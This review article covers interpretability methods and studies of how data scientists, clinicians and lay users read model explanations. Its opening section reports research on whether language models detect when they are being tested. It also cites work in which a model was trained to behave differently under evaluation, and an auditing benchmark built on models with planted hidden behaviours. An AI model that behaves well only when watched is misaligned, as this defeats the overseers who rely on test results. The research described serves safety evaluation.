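# How Interpretability Tools Are Used and Validated, by Specialists and by Non-Specialists

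## Interpretability tools and the people who use them

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain why a model produces the outputs it does. Developers do not write a neural network's rules by hand. They design a training process that adjusts the network's many numerical weights to fit the data, so nobody can simply read the reason for a particular output off those weights. Interpretability tools are software that produces evidence about such reasons. Some tools score the parts of an input by their effect on one prediction, and others read or change the numbers that a network computes between input and output. The evidence usually needs interpreting too, and one result can support two different conclusions.

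One example is research on whether language models can tell a test from ordinary use. This matters for safety because if a model behaved well only when tested, its test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Several groups have studied the question with probes, small classifiers that here predict whether a text comes from a test. The probes use the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that a network holds at each layer and each position in the text. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with eight billion parameters. The probe classed 98.8% of the questions from three standard benchmarks as tests, and none of the ordinary user requests. On a first reading, this suggests that the model detects when it is being tested.

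But benchmark questions also differ from ordinary requests in their layout, which follows rigid templates such as multiple choice. Devbunova had another language model rewrite ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, with no mention of a test, and the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. The probe missed every item in a set of conversational tests, which lacked the template. Rewriting the requests in formal academic prose without changing their layout had almost no effect. On this second reading, the probe had learned to recognise the layout of benchmark questions.

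Devbunova then retrained the probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, which cut the false alarms from 94.5% to 7.2%. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, and the retrained probe may have learned to tell the collections apart. Both probes also failed to classify any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety-testing benchmarks, as tests. The study covers one model and one simple type of probe, and Devbunova does not claim that models lack the awareness in question.

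Procedural use means running a tool by its instructions and accepting its output without checking the assumptions behind it. An example is someone who trains the original probe by the usual recipe, gets 98.8% and reports that the model knows when it is under test, without checking whether the test questions and ordinary requests differed in some other way that a probe could pick up. Investigation means using tools to form a hypothesis about a model, test it and try to refute it. An investigator would use the 98.8% to form a hypothesis, ask what else could have produced the figure, and look for prompts on which the competing explanations predict different results. Which way people work depends only partly on how much they know, since a specialist in a hurry can use a probe procedurally.

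One control is rarely enough. A later study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, so that the prompts in each pair differed only in whether their wording suggested a test or ordinary use. This matching controls for layout, but the experimenter still chooses the wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much that choice matters by combining six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, with identical tasks in all 36 combinations. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94 for one combination and −0.82 when only the ordinary-use wording was changed. A correlation based on four points is fragile, but the slope for a given wording was much the same when Noël recomputed it on separate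 halves of the test items. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. The result undermines the claim that a probe built from one wording can rank models by their awareness, but Noël, like Devbunova, leaves open whether models represent being tested.

### What five common methods take in and return

Feature attribution scores how much each part of a single input contributed to a model's prediction. The parts might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence, or the entries in a loan applicant's record. SHAP, a widely used example, divides the prediction among the parts using a rule from game theory. For images, the scores are often shown as a heatmap. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes a model that labels a photograph "wolf" because of the snow in the background. A person who learns this from an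 attribution can expect the model to misclassify other snowy pictures.

A probe is a classifier trained to detect a concept that a person has chosen, so it cannot find concepts that nobody thought to label. The researcher labels a set of texts according to whether the concept is present, records the model's activations on them, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations. The probe can then classify new activations, often with a probability. A linear probe also identifies a direction in activation space associated with the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for studying how networks compute, notes that defining a dataset for even one concept can take substantial human effort.

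A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations as combinations of features, with only a few features active at a time. Researchers give it far more features than an activation has dimensions, because they suspect that models pack more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions. For each activation, the SAE returns a short list of active features and their strengths. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The rebuilt activations are only approximate. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced real activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. SAEs trained on general text have also tended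 to lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them.

The logit lens converts a language model's intermediate activations into words. The model's final step turns its last activation into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The lens applies that step to the activation at each layer and returns the most likely tokens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used it on multilingual models to track the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent across layers. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), the tokens were easier to interpret from the middle layers onward than in the early ones.

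Activation patching requires two runs of the model. The researcher records an activation in one run, substitutes it for the corresponding activation in the other, and checks whether the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, one prompt asks for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Italy. If moving an activation from the Italian prompt into the French one changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries information the model uses to choose between the two cities. The experiment doesn't reveal information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. It also typically needs a new run for every component tested, which takes a lot of compute in large models.

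Probes, SAEs and the logit lens show what information someone can extract from a model's activations, but not whether the model relies on it. A probe detects a correlation between activations and labels, and the model may never use the pattern the probe found. The logit lens does capture an activation's direct effect on the output, but it misses the activation's effects through later layers. Patching tests whether the model uses an activation by changing it and letting the rest of the network respond. Feature attribution is also meant to measure influence, but of inputs and usually on a single prediction, and many versions estimate it from a local approximation that can be poor.

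Research on multilingual models shows why the difference matters. Suppose the logit lens returns English words from the middle layers of a model that is writing Chinese. The model may be working in English, or it may hold a concept shared by many languages, which the lens decodes as the closest English word. Reading more activations with the lens won't settle which is true. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) instead used patching to move activations from a German-to-Italian translation prompt into a French-to-Chinese prompt with a different concept, then measured which concept the model produced and in which language. The paper concludes that the models have language-independent representations of concepts.

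The same step can be taken for test awareness. Devbunova cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, found a direction in its activations associated with the behaviour, and suppressed the behaviour by removing that direction. This is evidence that the model used the direction, though the model had been deliberately trained to behave this way.

### Four kinds of user

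Many people who receive explanations have no training in machine learning, including loan applicants, patients, and experts in other fields such as doctors, judges and engineers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that domain experts care more about how the model works overall and rely less on explanations of single recommendations, since a clinician, for example, can often judge the case from the patient's data.

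Data scientists build and check models, mostly with ready-made software packages. They know how to produce an attribution but may not know the mathematics behind it. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge is textbook theory, instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply that theory with tools, and personal knowledge comes from experience. It found that, of 58 papers on interpretability, 23 described people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning and 15 described people with formal knowledge of it.

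Interpretability specialists study the methods themselves or use them to find out how a particular model computes. They can work directly with activations and weights, and can write a new control when an old one proves inadequate. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues judged that most available tools were best suited to machine-learning researchers doing interpretability research, and that novices could use only a few packages.

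Investigator agents are language models that choose and run auditing tools on their own. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built one on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent talks to a model in which the experimenters have planted a hidden behaviour, uses the tools they have given it, and then makes ten guesses about what the behaviour is. Like a person, an agent can use a tool uncritically and accept the first suggestive output as the answer.

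These groups overlap, and published studies draw the lines between them in different places. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers on the development of machine-learning systems in general and found that they often left expertise undefined. When studies do set criteria, these can be modest. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for bird identification, classed participants as high in machine-learning knowledge if they said they had taken a course or worked with such a system, which would put a specialist who trains SAEs in the same group as someone who once took an introductory course.

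Many studies do not report what their participants knew about AI. Only 34 of the 121 studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reported it. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 116 groups of participants. Nine had knowledge of both the medical domain and machine learning, but for most groups the studies did not specify any knowledge of machine learning.

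The results of such studies cannot simply be pooled. Ziadeh and Knoche found that some studies reported automation bias, the habit of accepting an AI recommendation over one's own judgement, while others reported little or none. The findings conflicted even among studies of domain experts using systems with a similar degree of automation. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute such contradictions partly to poor task descriptions and too little testing with the intended users. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from the published record, because checking it would require the missing descriptions.

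### Two meanings of "black box"

In *AuditBench* and much other technical work, a "black-box" tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a "white-box" tool inspects or changes the model's internals. In ordinary speech, a black box is a device whose user does not know how it works. (Brundage and colleagues use the phrase in something like this sense, but for the AI system itself.) The two meanings are independent. A SHAP calculation that needs only inputs and outputs is black-box in the technical sense, even if a statistician understands every step of it. A ready-made SAE is white-box because it operates on activations, but it is a black box in the ordinary sense to a beginner who downloads it with no idea where its features came from.

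From here on, "prompt-only tool" means a tool that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and "internals tool" means one that reads or changes activations or weights. "Procedural use" describes how a person uses a tool, and it can occur with either kind.

### What validation can establish

Validating a tool can mean showing that its output is faithful, that users read the output correctly, or that the tool improves their work. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

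Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Sharkey and colleagues judge a hypothesis about a network by how well it predicts the network's behaviour. Devbunova's rewritten requests were a test of this kind. Changing a prompt's layout changed the probe's output, which should not have happened if the probe had tracked the prompt's purpose. Users cannot judge faithfulness by whether an explanation seems sensible, because a sensible explanation can still be wrong.

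Whether people interpret a tool's output correctly depends on them as well as the tool. A loan applicant who sees a score showing that income counted heavily against the application may conclude that a higher income would have reversed the decision. Even if the score is accurate, it may not support that conclusion. To find out whether users draw the right inference, researchers have to ask them questions with known answers. Asking users how much they trust the explanation, or how clear they found it, doesn't measure this.

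Brundage and colleagues name two crucial criteria for an interpretability method: it must be faithful to the model, and it must give the user enough insight into how the model reaches its predictions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) groups both under "descriptive accuracy", in the lowest tier of its scheme for grading methods. The two still need separate tests, because a method can be faithful but confusing, or clear but false. The same tier also requires that the explanation be useful to particular people for a particular task, and that the model capture real relationships in the data. Otherwise, even a faithful explanation describes the model's mistakes rather than those relationships.

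Testing whether a tool improves a task requires comparing how the same kind of user does the same work with and without it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that performed well when assessed on their own sometimes failed to raise their agent's success rate at finding hidden behaviours. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it could not separate the signal from the noise or turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A human team might have done better or worse with the same output, so such a result applies only to the users and task in the experiment until someone repeats it with others.

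## How data scientists read feature attributions

Data scientists usually explain a model's predictions with feature attribution. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) surveyed researchers and practitioners and found that 70.6% of respondents used it, across 16 techniques, and that 44.1% of practitioners did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. These figures are rough, because the percentages would all fit a sample of only 34 people and those who find explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. SHAP is one of the most popular techniques, and its scores have an exact definition.

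### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The game-theory rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which divides a payment among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input features, and the payment is the difference between the model's prediction for one case and a baseline, usually its average prediction. The rule needs a value *v*(*S*) for every set *S* of features, which is the prediction when the model has only those features to go on. If *N* is the full set of *n* features, the score for feature *i* is

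$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. So the score is the average change in the prediction from adding feature *i*, over every order in which the features could be added one at a time.

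Suppose a model with two features, A and B, predicts 10 with neither feature, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. If A is added first, it raises the prediction by 20, and B then raises it by 30. If B is added first, it raises the prediction by 10, and A then raises it by 40. A's Shapley value is the average of 20 and 40, which is 30, and B's is the average of 30 and 10, which is 20. The two values add up to 50, the difference between the prediction and the baseline, as Shapley values always do. But 20 of those 50 points appear only when both features are present, and each value includes half of them, so someone who sees only the values cannot tell that A and B interact.

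The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so 20 features give more than a million. Software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of sets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Most models can't run with a missing value, so to leave out a feature, the software usually fills the gap with values from other cases in the data. "Interventional" versions draw these values without regard to the features that are present, while "conditional" versions draw only values that would normally occur alongside them.

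The choice between conditional and interventional attributions matters most when two features are copies of each other. Suppose a dataset records education twice, once as the name of a qualification and once as a number, and education raises a prediction from 10 to 30. In a conditional version, either column reveals the other, so the prediction is 30 with one column or both. The column added first is credited with 20 and the other with nothing, which averages to 10 each over both orders. An unrelated feature that adds 15 would rank first, although education moves the prediction more. In an interventional version, the result depends on which column the model uses. If it uses only one, that column gets all 20 and its copy gets zero. A data scientist who deletes features with low scores could therefore delete something important, or conclude that education hardly matters.

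The scores are also calculated only from the model's predictions, so they don't show what causes the outcome. In a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the fare might get a high score because expensive tickets went with better cabins. Charging a passenger more for the same cabin would have raised the predicted chance of survival, but not the actual chance. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) gives another reason not to read the scores as causes. It finds that different types of model can classify the same people identically and still produce different attributions. If a tree-based model and a linear model both reject a loan applicant, the advice about what to change may depend on which model is used, even though the applicant's finances are the same.

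### Faults that the plots could have revealed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use such tools to find ordinary faults in data and models. They interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then built those problems into a task based on 1994 US census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model in a notebook and answered ten questions, six of which targeted the problems. Five participants had SHAP plots of a tree-based model, and the other six had plots of a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM's prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, so its plots show the model itself.

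| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into four arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
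| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model from 20 misclassified cases | 8 of 11 |

Participants got credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing, so strict marking does not explain the low numbers. Nearly everyone noticed that the data were old, but the question practically prompted them to. The four faults in the data themselves were much harder to spot.

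Because the false ages made so many high earners 38, the model learned to predict high incomes at that age, and its plots had a spike there. One participant saw the spike, could not explain it, and decided that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result matched SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test could not have exposed the false ages, because they were in the data it used. SHAP had correctly described a model trained on bad data. Counting how many people had each age would have been a better check.

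Participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular. Two others gave up on them, one after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model, which suggests that they paid some attention to the content of the plots. But they were no more likely than the others to voice suspicions, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of respondents gave it a high readiness rating.

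Few respondents could say what the scores meant. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis for plots of a single prediction, and 1.9% did for the two other types of plot. About half did not understand the axis at all and often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the true label. In the example above, someone who mistook A's score for the prediction would think the model had predicted 30, when it had predicted 60.

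People read the GAM plots more accurately than the SHAP plots and with less mental effort. But the two groups also saw different models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots better and were more cautious about deploying the model. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, and experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27).

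### Ready-made plots and good-enough answers

The 2020 study had no group without a tool, so it could not establish whether the tools made people's judgement worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They divided 119 machine-learning practitioners into five groups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about the same kind of census data, again with false ages and a duplicated education column. One group worked in an ordinary notebook, and two had static plots from either a GAM or SHAP.

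The last two groups had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool. These let users filter the data, compare cases, and edit a person's details to see how the prediction changed. Kaur and colleagues expected the interactivity to make people spend longer and think more carefully.

| Group | Correct answers | Time on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
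|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 59.2% | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM plots | 44.2% | 3.9 minutes | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP plots | 42.4% | 4.6 minutes | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 40.9% | 3.3 minutes | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.6 minutes | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Every group with a tool did worse than the group without one. The interactive tools were no better than the static plots, and participants found them more work to use. Some complained about clutter and having to click too much to make a small change.

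Kaur and colleagues explain the results by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. They designed the answer options to detect this. In one question, participants saw one person's attribution plot with the model's prediction cropped out and had to work out what the model had predicted. The right method was to weigh all the positive contributions against all the negative ones. One wrong option was based on a single large negative bar, the model's starting value, which was easy to spot. Options that were plausible at a glance made up 39% of the answers in the ordinary notebook group and between 55% and 65% in the others. A few of these were also correct, but many were not.

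The ordinary notebook group had some access to attributions, so the experiment does not show that people are better off without them. The group's notebook included code for ranking the features and a link to software for explaining single predictions, and the hint for the cropped-plot question contained the plot itself. The group did not, however, start with finished plots. Its members read documentation and wrote their own code far more often than the others, and that effort may be what helped them. The difference in accuracy was also modest in absolute terms, at 15 to 18 percentage points, which is less than one of the five questions each person was asked.

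Across the whole experiment, people who were less sure of their answers tended to be right more often (the correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.25), though this may partly reflect the ordinary notebook group, which was both less confident and more accurate. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who felt they understood the plots read them more accurately. The two findings are compatible because someone can be rightly confident that they have read a value off a plot correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

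### What experts and novices did with SHAP

Experience was associated with better reading and more caution in the 2020 study, but in the 2024 study it did not predict whether people settled for a plausible answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied the role of experience more closely by watching 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore the Titanic passenger records and a tree-based model that predicted survival. Participants had a notebook containing SHAP plots and a SHAP tutorial based on a different dataset, and they could write their own code. They thought aloud during the sessions, which lasted 68 minutes on average.

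Afterwards they answered ten multiple-choice questions. Some tested whether they could read the plots, and others asked what a small change to a passenger's details would do, or why the model had misclassified someone. Novices answered 80.9% correctly and experts 74.2%. The two groups were about equally confident (5.95 and 6.1 out of 7).

The gap is weak evidence that novices are better, since it amounts to two-thirds of one question and Naqvi and colleagues report no significance test. Given how much scores varied within each group, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, slightly more than the gap itself. The result does give some reason to doubt that experts have a large advantage on questions like these. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores to how each group worked. Experts examined one plot of each kind and skimmed the rest, whereas novices studied the plots closely and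 went back to them before answering, which helps on a test that includes plot reading.

Participants' behavior during the session is more informative than their scores. Novices tended to over-use SHAP. They moved quickly from the data to the plots, treated the SHAP scores as the truth about the model, and did not check them by other means. They also used the plots to explain what happened on the ship. One suggested that passengers with expensive tickets survived because they were in safer places with more lifeboats. That may be true, but the SHAP plot showed only how the model's predictions varied with the fare. Another novice recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and thought that a single prediction confirmed it. Women were much more likely to survive, as a third novice correctly read from the plots. The mistake may have been a slip of the tongue, but it shows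 how easily a single prediction can seem to support a wrong reading.

Experts started from the data. They asked what the model was for, formed hypotheses, and used SHAP as one check among several, which is close to what investigation requires. But they tended to under-use it. Some dismissed the plots because they could not tell how SHAP calculated its scores, and others preferred to plot the data directly. One expert wondered whether a score of −0.86 was a slope, but a SHAP score is a feature's total contribution to one prediction, measured from the baseline. Many experts also stopped consulting the plots after forming a first impression and then relied on intuition.

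Several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. They noticed odd outputs that seemed to come from the model fitting too closely to a few unusual passengers, and concluded that SHAP was unreliable. Only two experts correctly separated the tool from the model and saw that the plots could help find such problems. The participants in 2020 made the opposite mistake with the false ages, accepting a strange pattern because the tool displayed it. In both cases, people missed a chance to find what was wrong with the data or the model.

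How far these findings generalise depends on who counted as an expert. Naqvi and colleagues gave everyone a 31-question test of AI literacy and set the boundary between novices and experts at 67%. They then interviewed each person and reassigned anyone whose knowledge did not match their score, which they describe as rare. Yet in their table of participants, 7 of the 11 novices scored above the boundary and one of the 12 experts scored below it. One novice had 40 months of work experience and scored 93.55%, equal to the highest expert score, while two experts had only five months of experience. The labels therefore depend heavily on the interviewers' judgement. That judgement may well be better than a multiple-choice test, but other researchers could not easily reproduce it, and the interviewers may have taken a cautious or critical manner as a sign of expertise. If so, the way the researchers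 formed the groups would explain part of the difference in caution between them.

An earlier round of recruitment produced 400 responses with high test scores, but in interviews most of these people turned out to know much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the sessions. Naqvi and colleagues discarded that round and recruited through universities, professional groups and trusted contacts instead. The 2020 survey and the 2024 experiment both recruited partly through social media and screened people by their own ratings of their experience, so some participants may have known less than they claimed.

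Participants in the final sample were 21 to 30 years old, with an average age of 25, so the study provides little evidence about people who have spent decades building models. The Titanic data are also a problem, because they are widely used in teaching and most people already know that women and first-class passengers were more likely to survive. A participant could reach the right answer from a plot, general knowledge or an old course exercise. The familiar data made the task accessible, but also made it unlikely that trusting SHAP would seriously mislead anyone. A stronger test would use unfamiliar data with known faults and count how often each group accepted a misleading pattern or rejected a useful one.

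### When attribution methods disagree

Running a second attribution method seems a natural way to check the first, but the two often disagree. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 would mean that their orders were unrelated. *Position: Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026) names three methods that often contradicted one another in that work:

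- LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the predictions for them
- KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only a model's inputs and outputs
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed data scientists. *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on software for comparing explanations, reports that the interviewees often encountered disagreements between methods but had no streamlined way to understand them. It relies on those interviews for this point, and the other 2026 papers also cite the study but do not report repeating it. They add more about why methods disagree than about what practitioners do next.

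Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the two-feature example, A's Shapley value is 30. A method that measures the effect of adding A to nothing would give it 20, and one that measures the effect of removing A from the full set would give it 40. All three numbers are correct. When a feature is duplicated, the methods can even rank features differently. If education appears in two columns and adds 20 in total, each column scores 20 when added alone, 10 as a conditional Shapley value, and zero when removed, because its copy remains. An unrelated feature worth 15 ranks below the two columns on the first measure and above them on the other two.

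*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends some checks before anyone treats a disagreement between two methods as real. Both methods should explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, use the same baseline, and fill in missing features the same way. Running each method with a larger computing budget then helps show how much of the difference is estimation error. The methods disagree in substance only if a difference remains after these checks.

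An investigator can use these checks to learn from disagreement between methods. For example, if two versions of SHAP differ only in how they fill in missing features, a large gap between their results may indicate related or duplicated columns. A procedural user is more likely to choose the ranking that looks most sensible because it fits what they already believed. In the survey described earlier, 44.1% of respondents compared explanations with expert knowledge and 38.2% used sanity checks, but only 11.8% ran user studies. Expert knowledge can help someone catch an absurd explanation, but it can also lead them to reject a correct explanation of an absurd model. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either, since some heatmap methods produce similar pictures even for a network with random weights.

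### Interpretation as shared work

In the experiments, each participant worked alone in a notebook, but in companies people often share the work. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields including banking, healthcare, transport and social media. They describe three roles, and one person can hold more than one of them. Model builders design and test a model. Model breakers, such as doctors, product managers and legal auditors, look for problems that the builders might miss. Model consumers use the model's output to make decisions.

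Data scientists start interpreting before there is a model to explain. One data scientist in banking began projects by asking business staff what they thought drove the outcome and going through the available variables with them. At some firms, model builders and auditors together wrote a document explaining what each feature meant and why its use was lawful. A physician described meetings every three weeks in which colleagues gave feedback on the models and the builders revised them. Someone at such a meeting might well know why a dataset contained so many 38-year-olds, or that two columns recorded the same thing.

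Many interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP to understand single predictions, but they were often uneasy about them. One found that LIME's results changed greatly with the random seed, the number that starts its sampling. He found SHAP more consistent, but said this did not make it good enough. Others used rankings of features to look for things the business could change. One consultant said that the top features were usually obvious, and that novel and useful ones began to appear around fifth or sixth place. Relying on these features is risky because correlated features can easily change places in the middle of a ranking, and because a feature can influence a prediction without influencing the outcome. Hong and colleagues note that recognising false signs of causation may require detailed knowledge of the subject.

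A fault may also originate outside the model. One interviewee described a problem that arose because someone had reused an earlier model's parameters when connecting a new model to the company's systems. The hard part was working out whether the data scientists or the engineers should fix it. An attribution would not have settled that question by itself, because it covers only the model and its inputs.

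Many interviewees said that persuading others to trust a model often took priority over understanding it themselves, and several valued explanations for winning over auditors or managers. An explanation chosen to persuade is unlikely to be the one that best exposes the model's faults. One user-experience researcher worried that colleagues were building on each other's confidence, so assumptions piled up unchecked.

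Hong and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and sought people with interpretability experience, so their interviewees may have been unusually thoughtful about it. They also relied on what people said about their work, and did not measure whether teams reached more accurate conclusions than individuals. Naqvi and colleagues suggest having team members write down their own reading of a plot before discussing it, so that experts who distrust SHAP don't discourage novices from reporting what they saw. They studied people only individually and have not yet tested the idea.

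## How people without machine-learning training use explanations

A data scientist who doubts an attribution can go back to the data or write some code. A patient or a doctor usually has only the explanation, so testing how such readers understand it matters more. Researchers seldom run these tests. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found them in 0.7% of papers.

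This figure comes from two searches of Scopus, a database of research papers. The first looked in titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainable AI" and returned 18,254 papers. The second kept only those that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback", which left 253. Three people scored each one, set aside 16 as off topic, and found 128 that had tested an explanation method on people in some way.

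The 0.7% figure counts the other 18,001 papers as having no human test, although nobody read them. The second search did not include "user study", a common name for such a test, so it probably missed some. The total also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues accept that a user test is often unnecessary. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but two of the three smaller reviews they cite found higher shares. One found tests in about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, and another in 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning. The third found no empirical tests in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. The true share is probably well above 1%, though in all these counts most papers offer no evidence that people understand the explanations.

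Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Some researchers only asked people whether the output was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. Others tested students when the intended users were pilots or doctors. Such tests can't show whether an explanation helps people notice a wrong prediction, because that requires an experiment in which the model is sometimes wrong.

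### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray each prediction was based on.

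The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood them had a reason to discount the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

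| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, about a fifth. The interval for this estimate runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of the loss. The experiment gives no good reason to rely on heatmaps against bias, though it doesn't prove they are useless.

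Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap shows which part of the image was relevant, and the reader has to work out why it affected the prediction. Someone who sees colour over a bone may assume the heatmap is imprecise, rather than that the model is estimating the patient's age. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to learn how the models behave, as they might over months of use.

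Later research on heatmaps has not been much more encouraging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and other attributions tended to improve clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts did better on both opinions and performance. Ud Din and colleagues call this research "methodologically fragile", and they rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

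### Explanations in plain language

Language models can now write out reasons for a prediction, which seem much easier to understand than a heatmap. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such reasons with older kinds of explanation. In the study, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a cancer) or an ordinary mole. They judged each photograph twice, once with the AI's prediction and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

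Each participant saw one of four things: the prediction and the model's confidence in it, a heatmap, similar photographs with the same label as the prediction, or written reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
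| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

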